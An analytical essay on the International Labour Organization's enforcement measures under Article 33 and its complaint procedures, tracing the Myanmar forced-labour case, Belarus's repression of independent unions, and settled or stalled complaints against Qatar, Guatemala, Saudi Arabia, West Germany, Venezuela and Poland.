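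The High-Level Team proposed appointing an independent person to whom victims could complain in confidence. In November 2001 the Governing Body asked for a permanent ILO presence in Myanmar. Negotiators reached a deal in Geneva on 19 March 2002, after nearly a week of talks. Under the terms printed in VOA's *Text of ILO Agreement With Burma* (2002), Myanmar would accept a liaison officer by June, with the same status as UN officials of comparable rank and a remit covering every activity relevant to ending forced labour. The text is barely a page long and leaves the practical details to later discussions. It contains no complaints procedure and does not mention the safety of people who complain.

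This omission soon proved serious. In 2003 a court convicted three people who had been in contact with the ILO of high treason and sentenced them to death. An ILO officer in the country could do little if people risked execution for talking to him. The sentences were later commuted on appeal, but the case halted a joint plan of action against forced labour.

Yet some victims did use the courts. *Comments on forced labour in Myanmar* (Charlesworth, 2011), a speech at the launch of Horsey's book about his work there, retells Horsey's story of a young woman who came to the ILO office in 2004 and said she would prosecute the officials who had forced her to work. The officials went to prison nine months later.

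### The crisis of 2005 and the complaints mechanism

The ILO's relationship with the junta nearly collapsed in 2005, after hardliners replaced the officials it had been dealing with. That February, a senior ILO mission visited to assess the top leadership's commitment. It cut the visit short after learning on arrival that the programme did not include the meetings it needed, according to a statement titled "ILO's Myanmar". Horsey received death threats, and the foreign minister told participants in a diplomacy course to cross the street if they saw him. The junta also threatened to leave the ILO. Leaving would have taken two years, but the junta could have closed the ILO's Yangon office at once.

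Myanmar never left the ILO. Charlesworth, following Horsey, attributes the recovery to new negotiating partners on the government side, the prospect that the ILO would ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on forced labour in Myanmar, and pressure from China. Although China had voted against the measures in 2000, it presumably wanted to stop the dispute from getting worse, and an agreement that kept Myanmar in the ILO would do that better than another open vote. A government that opposes penalties may still press its ally to settle, and the junta was more likely to listen to China than to the United States.

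In June 2006 the Conference called on the junta to start talks at once on a credible way of handling complaints. The talks led to an agreement in February 2007, the Supplementary Understanding, under which anyone living in Myanmar could tell the liaison officer that they had been made to do forced labour. The officer examined the claim in confidence and, if it seemed well founded, passed it with a written opinion to a government working group, whose members came from three ministries, the Attorney General's office and the Supreme Court. The working group sent it to the civilian or military authority best placed to investigate. The officer could meet complainants privately during and after the case to check that nobody had punished them for coming forward.

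The procedure protected complainants better than the 2002 agreement had, but the state still investigated itself. Few people complained at first, but more did as the public learned about the law. Complaints were generally most often about the recruitment of children into the army. Punishments were slow to follow. Charlesworth notes the ILO's observation that none of the complaints it received and investigated had led to a prosecution for forced labour in 2009.

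In June 2012 the government told the Conference that the army had disciplined 166 of its personnel for forced labour and under-age recruitment since the mechanism began. It also said that 28 officers and 142 other officials had faced action under section 374, and that five members of the military had been prosecuted under new orders issued that April. The government's own figures suggest that the army preferred internal discipline to the criminal courts, although in 1998 the commissioners had asked for criminal penalties.

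### The lifting of the measures

In 2011 the junta dissolved itself and handed power to a nominally civilian government led largely by former officers. Within months, the country made changes that the ILO had sought for decades. A 2011 law allowed independent trade unions. In February 2012 parliament repealed the Village Act and the Towns Act, and in March it made forced labour punishable by prison and fines. It had taken almost fourteen years to carry out the first of the three recommendations.

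On 13 June 2012 the Conference restored normal technical cooperation with Myanmar and the country's place at meetings. It also suspended for one year its request that members review their relations with Myanmar. It reasoned that keeping the measures would no longer help bring about compliance. In June 2013, still without a second inquiry, it lifted the remaining measures, while the Governing Body kept the case under review.

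Myanmar had not yet complied in full. In its 2012 observations, the Committee of Experts said that the government still had to stop the army from imposing forced labour and to enforce the penalties. The liaison officer reported a noticeable reduction that year, but complaints were still coming in. The government and the ILO had agreed a plan to end the practice by 2015. In *EU Moving To Reward Promises Rather Than Results*, the International Trade Union Confederation criticised the EU for calling, only two days after the Conference's decision, for the rapid return of tariff preferences when people in many parts of the country were still doing forced labour.

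The unions' argument about the order of events had merit. But the Conference had reason to reward a government that was changing its laws, since reformers who get nothing in return may lose the argument at home. It could have set more specific tests for each step, such as a number of completed prosecutions or free access to conflict areas. Instead it gave up most of its leverage at once and relied on the government's stated intentions for the remaining reforms.

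### What caused the change

The best evidence that the ILO influenced the junta is that the junta made concessions shortly before ILO meetings in Geneva. The first order, in May 1999, came the month before the Conference met, and the ban on forced labour in October 2000 came three weeks before the Governing Body's vote. Negotiators signed the liaison officer agreement just in time for a Governing Body session, and the complaints mechanism followed the same pattern in 2007. Mathieson recounts that military intelligence officers paid the fines of arrested farmers before one session to avoid a more critical report.

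However, much of the pressure came from the prospect of further steps, and rather little from the measures already in force. The junta banned forced labour while it still had a chance of avoiding the measures. Once the measures applied and most members did nothing, the ILO had to find new threats, such as going to the Court. Others also influenced the junta. According to Human Rights Watch, a new UN envoy, Razali Ismail, met the junta's leader, Than Shwe, between 9 and 12 October 2000. This was about two weeks before the ban. Razali was mainly concerned with political dialogue, so the ILO mission that month is the likelier cause of the ban, but the generals may have been trying to satisfy several critics at once.

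Western sanctions explain less of the junta's cooperation on forced labour than their size would suggest. They were aimed above all at democracy, on which the junta conceded almost nothing between 2000 and 2007, while it let an outside organisation receive complaints against its own soldiers. If general economic pain had been driving its decisions, we might expect concessions on both. Forced labour was much easier to concede than power, though, and the wish to improve relations with the West may have helped. Sanctions probably mattered more after 2011, when the new government wanted them lifted. Nicholas Henry, who interviewed union leaders and ILO officials, argues that trade unions had made compliance with ILO standards a key condition for lifting sanctions, and that this led the government to pass the new labour laws. By May 2014 the government recognised 766 unions in three federations,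 with about 65,700 members.

Horsey thinks that pressure and what he calls "relentless engagement" succeeded only in combination. The pressure had to be strong enough to make the regime move at all, and the ILO then had to negotiate painstakingly over small steps that the regime would accept and the ILO's members would find credible. The publisher of his book, *Ending Forced Labour in Myanmar*, describes the case as a rare success in influencing that regime. Horsey ran the ILO's office, so he had a stake in this account, but he also warns that the army in particular had a very long way to go. Engagement alone probably could not have worked, since the ILO had no resident staff in Myanmar until after the resolution.

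Francis Maupain, a former ILO legal adviser who took part in the dealings with Myanmar, treated the case as a test of the whole organisation. He published his reflections in *Is the ILO Effective in Upholding Labour Rights?* (Maupain, 2005) in the year of the crisis, two years before the complaints mechanism existed. Any verdict on Article 33 depends on when it is made. In 2005, soldiers were ignoring a legal ban and the ILO office was close to expulsion. Seven years later the same measures looked far more successful, partly because of a political opening that the ILO had not brought about.

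Critics doubt how deep the change went. In *Lawfare and impunity in Burma since the 2000 ban on forced labour*, MaClean (2012) accepts that the ban and the mechanism were tangible results, but describes how both sides used the law as a weapon and how impunity continued. Charlesworth reports the objections of Nick Cheesman, who thought the ILO took too much care to stay within limits acceptable to the government. It tended to blame forced labour on stubborn local officials, when more senior people were responsible. Lawyers who worked with it on cases lost their licences or went to prison, although it got some of them released. The ILO probably had to be this cautious to keep an office in such a country, but complainants and their lawyers suffered most from that caution.

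The political opening of 2011 explains the new laws better than Article 33 does, but it cannot explain concessions made up to eleven years earlier. The resolution probably helped the ILO enter the country and stay there, and some victims obtained redress as a result. By the time of the reforms, the ILO also had a working complaints system and detailed knowledge of what needed to change in the law, which must have made the new government's task easier.

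Mathieson reports that forced labour fell most in the central heartland and the towns, and remained a serious problem in areas of ethnic conflict, where the army had the most use for it and outsiders had the least access. The 2008 constitution still allowed the state to assign duties "in the interest of the public". A later attempt to remove that exception won a majority in parliament, where the army held a quarter of the seats, but not the required three quarters. According to the ILO's 2023 report, the government punished nobody under either the 2012 forced labour law or the Penal Code between July 2018 and July 2019. The army seized power again in February 2021.

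## Belarus since 2003 and Myanmar since 2021: the second and third uses

The Conference waited 23 years before using Article 33 again, this time against Belarus. Conceding was riskier for Belarus's government than it had been for Myanmar's generals in 2000, because their army could stop seizing porters and they would still hold power. The complaint against Belarus concerned independent trade unions, which President Alexander Lukashenko, in office since 1994, saw as a political threat. He had some reason to, since a free union in neighbouring Poland had helped bring down a government.

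### From the complaint to the crackdown

Workers' delegates filed the complaint at the June 2003 Conference, under the conventions on freedom of association (No. 87) and collective bargaining (No. 98). That November the Governing Body appointed three commissioners, who completed their report in July 2004. They found that the authorities interfered in unions' internal affairs and used registration rules to keep independent unions from forming. For instance, a new union needed a legal address, which in practice often meant a room from the employer, usually the state. The commissioners' twelve recommendations, most of them due by June 2005, ranged from registering the unions that officials had turned away to guaranteeing independent courts.

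The EU was the first to impose an economic penalty on Belarus. In December 2006 its governments decided to withdraw the reduced tariffs on Belarusian exports from June 2007. The withdrawal had little discernible effect. Oil products and potash made up most of Belarus's exports to the EU, and importers paid little or no duty on them with or without the reductions. The higher tariffs fell mainly on smaller industries such as textiles and wood products. Meanwhile, Russia was supplying Belarus with cheap oil and gas worth far more than the tariffs.

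The government made some concessions in these years. It gave the main independent federation, the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions (BKDP), a seat on the national council that discusses labour policy. In 2015 it dropped a rule that a workplace union had to enrol at least 10 per cent of the staff. The tariffs and the ILO's patient visits may each have contributed. But the government kept the rule on legal addresses, and the EU never restored the preferences.

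The situation got much worse after August 2020, when Lukashenko claimed victory in an election that the opposition and Western governments considered rigged. Workers at several large state factories joined the protests and went on strike. The BKDP condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that April the security services arrested its leaders. In July the Supreme Court dissolved the BKDP and its member unions. In December a court sentenced the BKDP's chair, Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who was then a member of the ILO's Governing Body, to four years in prison.

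### What the Conference asked for in 2023

In March 2023 the Governing Body voted 39 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to recommend measures under Article 33. It also called on Minsk to admit an urgent mission of government, employer and worker representatives to visit the unionists in prison. On 24 March the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Yarashuk and two of his colleagues, according to Scoop's *Belarus*. The Conference adopted the resolution on 12 June by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, so about a third of participating delegates did not support it.

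The Conference's main request, that members review their relations with the government, followed the wording of 2000. The Conference also asked members not to return Belarusian unionists to a country where they would face persecution (the principle of non-refoulement). It asked other international organisations to stop any activity that might help the government justify its inaction, and it decided to hold a special sitting on Belarus every year until the government complied.

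Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023), published by an organisation of exiled Belarusian unionists, lists what the government would have to do: drop all charges, free some 40 union leaders and activists, protect strikers from discrimination and reinstate people who had lost their jobs for striking. It also says that members usually respond to such a resolution with economic sanctions, such as import bans and limits on financial transactions. This was optimistic, because the Conference had not named any sanction and most members had done nothing in the only earlier case.

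### Two missions and an envoy

The government has since repeated its old arguments. In January 2025 it sent the ILO comments that it had already submitted to other ILO bodies. It complained that the supervisors had ignored its arguments and listened to "illegitimate structures", and asked for those arguments to go before the Governing Body again in full.

Since late 2024 the Governing Body has asked Belarus to accept two missions. Independent doctors would examine the imprisoned unionists and offer treatment, and a group of government, employer and worker representatives would assess the general situation. Belarus has admitted neither. The Governing Body also wanted a special envoy to visit the detained unionists, help get them released and explore how the BKDP could regain legal recognition and return to the national council, a concession Belarus had already made once. In March 2025, almost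 two years after the resolution, the Director-General was still looking for a way to appoint the envoy.

Lélio Bentes Corrêa, a Brazilian labour judge, took the post later in 2025. The Governing Body extended his mandate through 2026, although Minsk does not accept it, according to Salidarnast's *Now authorities accuse ILO itself* (2025). The European Union's statement on Belarus, *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026), reports that Bentes Corrêa approached the Belarusian authorities before anyone else and that they declined to talk to him. They then accused him over his contacts with other people.

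The other members are still pressing Belarus. In March 2026 the Governing Body renewed its demands by 40 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions, almost the same result as three years earlier. Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate* reports that the envoy asked for the release of Vatslau Areshka, a union activist who has effectively lost his sight in detention, and that the deputy labour minister, Aleh Takun, denied any violations. A steady majority seems to make very little difference to a government that has stopped caring about it.

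ILO members control admission to their own meetings, one of the few matters they can decide for themselves. The state-aligned Federation of Trade Unions of Belarus normally represents the country's workers there, and the Governing Body has sent its information on Belarus to the committee that checks delegates' credentials. Under the ILO's constitution, the Conference can exclude an improperly chosen delegate by a two-thirds vote, which would embarrass the Belarusian government but would not free any prisoners.

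Fewer unionists are now in prison. The count was 40 in June 2023. The BKDP listed 30 in January 2025, including some who were under other restrictions on their movement, and Yarashuk put the number in detention at 20 in March 2026. These counts are only roughly comparable, because the BKDP left at least seven cases off its 2025 list for fear of provoking more persecution. Some prisoners were released because they had served their sentences. Others received pardons, which the BKDP says require an admission of guilt, and officials press relatives to persuade prisoners to sign one.

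The punishment also continues after release. In January 2025 the BKDP counted another 30 people who were out of prison but still had a conviction. In December 2024 the Council of Ministers sent parliament a bill to bar anyone convicted of an "extremist" crime from teaching or other regular work with children, even after the conviction was expunged. Exile offers only partial safety. A court sentenced the union lawyer Leonid Soudalenko in his absence to five years, and his state-appointed defence lawyer refused to give him a copy of the verdict.

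### Who got Yarashuk out

Yarashuk left prison on 11 September 2025, and the authorities sent him straight across the border to Lithuania. Another union leader, Henadz Fiadynich, left with him. They were among 52 prisoners Lukashenko freed that day after talks with John Coale, an envoy of Donald Trump. In return, the United States lifted sanctions on Belavia, the Belarusian state airline.

American diplomacy is by far the better explanation for the release. The timing fits, and the United States gave Lukashenko something he wanted, which the ILO could not do. Most of the others in the group were politicians, journalists and foreigners, who were of no particular interest to the ILO. Meanwhile, Minsk was not replying to the ILO's envoy. In December 2025 the same American channel led to another exchange, in which Lukashenko freed 123 prisoners and the United States eased sanctions on Belarusian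 potash.

The ILO may still have helped Yarashuk get onto the list. His seat on the Governing Body made him better known abroad than most prisoners, and unions had campaigned for him since his arrest. Neither government has explained how they chose the names, so this is a guess.

The terms of the release were also far from what the Conference had asked for. The government kept the two men's passports and stopped their pensions. In the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), the Governing Body notes the release without welcoming it and urges Minsk to return the passports and resume the payments. By March 2026 Minsk had done neither. The passports matter because, according to the European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a statement to the annual Conference, Belarusian law effectively prevents exiles from getting new identity documents abroad, and without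 them they cannot claim a pension.

The American deals plainly benefited the prisoners who were freed. But the United States gave up part of its leverage without getting any change in the rules on unions, and the resolution did not stop it from doing so. Lukashenko could also replace the freed prisoners with new ones. The EU welcomed the release of 250 more political prisoners in March 2026 and in the same statement deplored new arrests and re-arrests. It put the number of political prisoners at more than 900 that month and almost 850 in June.

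### Myanmar after the coup

Myanmar came back to the ILO's attention for a different reason from the first time. After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, many of the unions that had formed legally over the previous decade joined the protests and strikes against it. The junta declared 16 labour organisations illegal, and its forces arrested, beat and killed unionists. In March 2022 the Governing Body ordered an inquiry without waiting for a delegate to complain.

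The new commission covered freedom of association as well as forced labour. Its report of October 2023 found that the military authorities were violating the conventions on both. It called on them to stop the violence against unionists, release those in detention and drop the charges. It also called on them to restore the civil liberties they had suspended and to end forced labour and forced recruitment. Forced labour had never fully stopped, and the findings show that little of the progress made before 2013 was secure against a change of government.

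The charge of forced labour became more complicated in February 2024, when the junta activated a conscription law. The Forced Labour Convention exempts compulsory military service, but only for work of a purely military character. It may therefore exempt a conscript sent to fight, but it still covers a conscript sent to build a road and a villager forced to carry ammunition.

There was also some doubt about who should answer for Myanmar. After the coup, the Conference left the country's seats empty because the junta and its opponents both claimed to represent it. ILO documents refer to "the military authorities" rather than "the government". Both choices denied the generals recognition, which they seem to want, but also left them with less to lose from a quarrel with the organisation.

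### The resolution of June 2025

The Conference adopted the third Article 33 resolution on 5 June 2025, by consensus according to Fortify Rights (2025), a human rights group. Russia and China had voted against the measures in 2000, but neither openly opposed this resolution. This may be partly because the junta had no delegation there to lobby for votes against it. Joining a consensus also commits a government to little, and it did not require Russia or China, which have both supplied the junta with arms, to promise to stop.

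The Conference was much more specific this time. Besides the usual request to review relations, it asked members to look at the supply of weapons and jet fuel and the flow of money to the junta. Jet fuel is a sensible choice because the army relies heavily on air strikes and Myanmar has to import its aviation fuel. Just Style, a clothing trade publication, reported that the request also extends to businesses and labour organisations, which should examine their investments and supply chains for anything that might support the military. As with Belarus, the Conference also called for the protection of unionists in exile.

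Specific wording makes it easier to tell whether a member has done anything. A government can claim to have "reviewed its relations", but shipping records may show whether a tanker of aviation fuel left its ports. The Conference still didn't require anyone to publish such records or set a date for ending the supply.

The junta dismissed the resolution as "politically motivated", according to The Star's *Junta protests UN labour violations resolution* (2025). It has not carried out the recommendations. In March 2026 the European Union called the junta's non-compliance "continued and deliberate" in its statement on Myanmar, *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026).

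### Twelve releases

The junta nevertheless released three prominent unionists in October 2025, including one whose release the commissioners had asked for, and another nine labour rights defenders in February 2026. The October releases came four months after the resolution, so the ILO may have had some influence. But the junta also hoped that elections in December and January would make it look respectable, and freeing well-known prisoners served the same purpose.

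The February group is even weaker evidence. The junta had arrested all nine in 2025, the year of the resolution, so their release only reversed those arrests. In June 2026 the European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a second statement to that Conference, acknowledged the releases but said they fell short of "genuine engagement". Forced labour and forced recruitment continued, and other armed groups were responsible as well as the army. Some reports concerned Rohingya men and boys.

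### Monitoring without the junta's consent

The ILO has been building a mechanism to document violations confidentially. The EU hopes the evidence will help hold offenders to account, inform the Governing Body's decisions and show foreign companies what they risk supporting. In March 2026 the EU welcomed progress in developing the mechanism. In June the EU was still calling for work to make it operational, with enough money and in consultation with employers and unions.

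Unlike the 2007 complaints system, a mechanism the junta has not agreed to cannot get the authorities to act on a case. But its findings may be more candid, because the ILO does not need to word them so that the army will accept them. Informants face at least as much risk as before. The EU has asked the junta to guarantee that nobody will suffer for speaking to an ILO mission, but no mission has yet received the assurances it would need to go.

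### What members did after the resolutions

The Conference asked members to report their measures on Belarus to the Director-General. In the ILO's report of March 2025, the section on measures by member states has only one entry, from Thailand. The Thai government wrote in November 2024 that it would not return people to danger, although it has not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention. It already had a procedure for people seeking protection, and no Belarusian had yet applied. Thailand reported no new measures, and its policy probably had no effect on Belarus.

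The EU has done more in practice, but very little because of Article 33. It imposed most of its sanctions on Belarus before June 2023, in response to the 2020 election, the forced landing of a passenger jet in 2021 and Belarusian help for the invasion of Ukraine. Its later measures have mainly concerned the war and repression in general. In June 2026 it told the Conference that it would take measures in line with the resolution "as needed", but named none. The European Parliament cited the resolution in January 2025 when it urged countries not to extradite Belarusian exiles. This is perhaps the clearest case of a political body using the text, though the Parliament's request was not binding either.

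The pattern is similar for Myanmar. The EU had an arms embargo long before 2025, and the United States, Britain and Canada had acted against the supply of jet fuel by 2023. In its two statements of 2026, the EU reaffirmed its commitment to the resolution but announced no new measure. In July 2025, seven weeks after the Conference had acted by consensus, the United States instead lifted sanctions on several allies of the junta, including businessmen it had earlier linked to arms production.

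The EU has also kept duty-free access for goods from Myanmar, although it withdrew trade preferences over forced labour in 1997. It has good reason to hesitate, because the first to suffer would be the hundreds of thousands of people, most of them women, who work in the country's clothing factories. Unions want it to act anyway. IndustriALL's *EU Myanmar trade* (24 November 2026) reported growing demands to end the benefits because of their link to military funding.

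People in Myanmar already disagree about whether the Article 33 resolution has caused unemployment. The military's supporters say it has. The Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar instead blames the junta's economic mismanagement, especially its limits on import licences and foreign currency, according to a November 2026 report in Burmese by DVB, a Myanmar news organisation. The confederation has an obvious interest in saying so, but a June 2026 survey by the European business chamber in Myanmar also found that companies were struggling with import permits and fuel prices. Unilever plans to sell its stake in a joint venture there and leave in 2027, and a local manufacturer suggested import licences as one likely reason. If the confederation is right, the resolution has not put these workers out of a job, but it has also done little to make companies leave.

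Norway offers a more direct example of follow-up. In late October 2026, exiled union leaders from Belarus and Myanmar met Norway's national ILO committee, which includes the government, employers and unions. The Governing Body had recommended meetings of this kind. In *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo*, Bart (2026) reports that the visitors discussed how to put the ILO's decisions into practice. According to DVB, Norway's largest union confederation has also called for a halt to Norwegian investment in Myanmar and to imports from it. The Norwegian government has not yet adopted this demand.

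### The state of both cases in late 2026

Belarus had until 21 September 2026 to report to the ILO the concrete steps it had taken, so that the Governing Body could consider them in November. Shortly before that session, Bart found no fundamental change inside Belarus, even though he was writing for a union website with a strong interest in Article 33 succeeding.

Myanmar was due to be discussed at the same session on 17 November. Aung Naing (2026) reports in *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands* that, during the session, the Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar filed a new complaint about the junta's treatment of migrant workers. The junta requires them to send 25 per cent of their wages home and controls the identity certificates they use abroad. The complaint is relevant to the flow of funds that the Conference had asked members to examine,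 because remittances can supply the junta with foreign currency. A wider discussion is planned for February 2027.

The Governing Body's decisions on the existing measures against Belarus and Myanmar do not seem to have become public by early December. Neither government is known to have done anything in the preceding months that would have given members a reason to lift the measures.

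## Complaints that ended in settlement, stalemate or withdrawal

At the November 2026 session that was due to review Belarus and Myanmar, the Governing Body also closed complaints against Guatemala and Saudi Arabia, neither of which had faced an inquiry. Serious complaints usually end this way, with a bargain reached while an inquiry is only a threat. A few governments have waited out an adverse report without facing any measures, and Poland and Nicaragua gave notice that they would leave the ILO.

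### Qatar, 2014 to 2017

In June 2014, workers' delegates filed a complaint against Qatar under the conventions on forced labour and labour inspection. Qatar was relying on migrants to build what it needed to host the 2022 football World Cup. Under its kafala (sponsorship) system, migrants needed their employer's consent to change jobs or leave the country. In March 2016 the Governing Body gave Qatar a year to reform, and a year later it postponed its decision on an inquiry to November 2017, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO decision on complaint concerning Qatar's non-observance* (2017).

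Qatar used the extra months to pass laws, in August 2017, on domestic workers and on committees to settle labour disputes. The Governing Body commended it for both in its decision, reproduced in the ILO's *Complaint against Qatar, 331st Governing Body Session* (2017). Two weeks before the Governing Body met in November, state media announced 36 agreements on worker protection with the countries that supplied much of Qatar's labour. The government also committed to three years of technical cooperation with the ILO. *ILO closes workers' complaint against World Cup host Qatar* (Nebehay, 2017) reported that the Governing Body closed the complaint unanimously on 8 November after 45 minutes. The workers' spokeswoman, Catelene Passchier, supported the deal but warned that "nice words and good intentions are not sufficient".

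The timing suggests that the threat of an inquiry worked, though Qatar had other reasons to seek goodwill. The World Cup had brought it years of bad press, and in June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states had cut off trade and transport with it. Qatar also kept changing its laws after the complaint was closed. It ended the exit permit requirement for most workers in 2018, and in 2020 it let migrants change jobs without their employer's permission.

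Kunti, however, calls the reforms largely cosmetic and reports that wage theft and passport confiscation are still rampant, and that unions and strikes remain banned. He also questions the ILO's independence because it accepted $25 million from Qatar for its Doha office. The New York Times reported that Qatar had pressed the ILO not to investigate abuses, which the ILO denied. Even without improper pressure, Qatar's funding of the office gave the ILO a reason to describe the country's progress favourably.

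### Guatemala, 2012 to 2026

Guatemala settled two separate complaints, although the local press tends to describe a single case lasting 14 years, as in Prensa Libre's *OIT pone fin a queja laboral contra Guatemala después de 14 años* (2026). Workers' delegates filed the first complaint in 2012 over murders of union leaders, threats and dismissals. The government adopted a roadmap of reforms in 2013 and signed agreements with employers and unions in 2017, and the Governing Body closed the complaint on 8 November 2018, according to the law firm Ogletree.

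Less than five years later, in June 2023, workers' delegates again asked for a Commission of Inquiry (Scoop's *This Year's International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO*). Luc Triangle, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), said that a plan agreed in 2022 for carrying out the roadmap had so far achieved nothing (Equal Times' *Democracy and the world of work*). The Governing Body had evidently closed the 2012 complaint too early. The unions could file again, so closing a complaint too soon can be undone, though only after years of delay.

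A new president, Bernardo Arévalo, took office in January 2024 and was much more open to the unions, but the violence continued. That year, assassins killed a health worker, a teacher and a clothing-factory organiser, all active in unions, according to PBI Canada's *International Labour Organization to report on Guatemala's compliance with ILO conventions* (2026). In November 2025 the Governing Body put off its decision for another year.

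When the year was up, Guatemala sent ministry officials, Supreme Court judges and prosecutors to Geneva to present its progress. On 16 November 2026 the Governing Body closed the complaint by consensus (Barrios Mendez (2026), in *Guatemala participa en la 358.ª reunión del Consejo de Administración*). The labour minister, Miriam Roquel, said the alternative was an inquiry that could have led the European Union and the United States to refuse Guatemalan products (Naya (2026), in *Cierran queja contra Guatemala por vulneración de derechos laborales*).

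No ILO rule would have closed either market. The United States had even lost a labour case against Guatemala under their trade agreement in 2017, because the arbitrators did not think it had proved an effect on trade. A minister also has an interest in exaggerating a danger she has just averted. Still, a small exporting country could plausibly have worried about how buyers and foreign governments would respond to an adverse report, and this worry may have influenced it more than the ILO's own powers did.

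The Governing Body has handled Bangladesh more cautiously. A complaint against the country has been pending since 2019, and the government has been working through its own road map. The ILO reports that in March 2026 the Governing Body noted some progress but deferred its decision on the complaint to March 2027 or later. The threat of further action remains, but it must lose some of its force when the Governing Body postpones it every year.

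### Saudi Arabia, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, African-led unions from 36 countries filed a complaint against Saudi Arabia, the host of the 2034 World Cup, alleging forced labour and wage theft. The ILO signed a renewed cooperation agreement with the Saudi government the same day, according to Africanews' *African trade unions want Saudi Arabia probed for worker abuse racism* (2025). Saudi Arabia tried to have the complaint thrown out, but the Governing Body accepted it for consideration that November.

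Saudi Arabia asked for the complaint to be dismissed, citing recent reforms and procedural objections. It argued that testimony from anonymous victims deserved little weight, and then named the leader of one of the complaining unions. In Human Rights Watch's *ILO* (2026), six human rights groups objected, pointing out that Saudi Arabia had recently cut the fines by more than two-thirds for employers who confiscate passports. They also warned that closing the case early would discourage other unions from using Article 26.

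The Governing Body deferred the complaint in March 2026, and the Saudi government and the unions began to bargain. The unions were divided. Building and Wood Workers' International, a global federation, held that dialogue should not replace the complaint, while the ITUC led the approach to the Saudi government, according to Kunti. The government and the unions reached an agreement, and the Governing Body closed the case on 16 November.

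The agreement sets up a framework for 2027 to 2031 that covers areas including recruitment, wages, safety, inspection and freedom to change jobs. A joint working group will review progress every six months (Powell (2026), in *ILO closes Saudi Arabia complaint over Migrant Worker abuses*). Kunti adds that the two sides will jointly inspect working conditions, which could be the most useful part of the agreement. Amnesty International objects that the agreement contains no specific legal changes, public benchmarks or independent monitoring.

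The Saudi government got the complaint closed, as it had asked, but eight months late and in exchange for promises. Its terms look softer than Qatar's, because Qatar had passed several new laws by the time its complaint ended, while the Saudi framework starts only after the unions have given up their main means of pressure. The unions could file another complaint if nothing happens, as the unions did with Guatemala.

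### West Germany and the findings it rejected

An ILO inquiry found against West Germany, but the country suffered no penalty. In 1972 its federal and state governments agreed to bar people they considered disloyal to the constitution from public service jobs, including teaching and driving trains. Most of those they turned away or dismissed were on the left, and many belonged to a small, legal communist party. A Soviet-aligned union federation took the matter to the ILO in 1984, and the Governing Body appointed a Commission of Inquiry in 1985.

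In 1987 two of the three commissioners found that the practice went beyond what the convention on discrimination in employment (No. 111) allows, and the third dissented. The government replied that it disagreed and would not take the case to the International Court of Justice. The court could have settled a good-faith disagreement over the convention, so the government's choice not to use it puts the case close to the line between disagreement and defiance. The Governing Body never recommended measures under Article 33, leaving the Committee of Experts to continue commenting.

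West Germany held one of the ten permanent government seats on the Governing Body, which the ILO reserves for states "of chief industrial importance". The seat probably helped it receive lenient treatment, but there were other reasons too. The finding was split, nobody was in prison, and many Western members probably saw the complaint as the Soviet bloc's response to the inquiry into Poland. The Conference had also never used Article 33 against any state, so West Germany was not spared a penalty that others had received.

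The German states gave up routine screening anyway, several of them by the time of the report and Bavaria, the last, in 1991. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine for Dorothea Vogt, a teacher dismissed over her work for the communist party, and Germany paid her compensation. The ILO's findings may have helped critics within Germany, but domestic politics ended the screening, and Vogt was compensated only after a binding court ruling.

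### Venezuela's plan of action

Employers' delegates filed the complaint against Venezuela in 2015, after years of harassment of the main business federation. The Governing Body ordered an inquiry in 2018. The commissioners reported in 2019 that the authorities were persecuting employers and independent unions, failing to consult them, and setting the minimum wage without them. In 2020 the government declined to accept the recommendations, but it did not appeal to the Court.

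Some members wanted to consider stronger measures, but the Governing Body chose to keep talking. In 2022 Venezuela's government opened a Social Dialogue Forum with employers and unions, with the ILO's help, which led to an agreed plan of action. The plan gave everyone a reason not to invoke Article 33, but how it helped Venezuelan workers is much less clear. The official minimum wage stayed at 130 bolívars a month from March 2022, and by late 2025 inflation had reduced its value to less than a dollar.

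The ILO reports that its Governing Body deplored the lack of progress in November 2025. The Forum's fifth session was overdue, the government was not following the agreed method for setting wages, and there was still no arrangement for an ILO adviser on social dialogue. But by spring 2026 the government had started consulting on the minimum wage, announced a session of the Forum for April and released several union leaders between January and March.

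The ILO deserves little of the credit for these releases. On 3 January American forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro, and the leaders who took over began freeing political prisoners of all kinds. The Governing Body still regretted the lack of progress on the recommendations and asked for another report by 21 September 2026, seven years after the inquiry.

### Leaving the ILO

A member can leave the ILO two years after the Director-General receives its notice of withdrawal, but only if it has paid all its dues. The conventions it has ratified have their own exit clauses, and most of the important ones allow denunciation during only one year in every ten. A state cannot denounce Convention No. 87 until July 2030, and the denunciation takes effect a year later, so the state remains bound until at least July 2031.

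A departing state can no longer send delegates or vote. Its duties survive, but the ILO may lose its strongest means of enforcing them, Article 33. That article applies to "any Member" that fails to carry out recommendations, and it is doubtful whether the Conference could use it against a state that has left.

The United States gave notice in 1975 that it would leave the ILO, in protest at what it saw as Soviet influence and political bias. It left in 1977 and came back in 1980. Because it had been paying a quarter of the ILO's budget, leaving gave it leverage that no small country under investigation has.

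In November 1984, Poland gave two years' notice that it would leave the ILO. Its government had imposed martial law in December 1981 and dissolved the independent union Solidarity the following year. An ILO commission of inquiry, with which the government refused to cooperate, found that Poland had violated the conventions on freedom of association and collective bargaining. The government called the inquiry interference in its internal affairs. Poland postponed its departure when the notice period ended, and in 1987 it decided to stay.

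The long notice period probably helped keep Poland in the ILO. If Poland could have left immediately in 1984, when the government was angry, it might well have done so. By 1986 the government was releasing political prisoners and had rejoined the International Monetary Fund in search of Western credit, and leaving a UN agency would have undermined these efforts. Solidarity became legal again in April 1989. Its leader, Lech Wałęsa, later said that the inquiry had contributed significantly to the change. He was in a good position to judge its value to people inside the country, though he had also benefited from it and was grateful.

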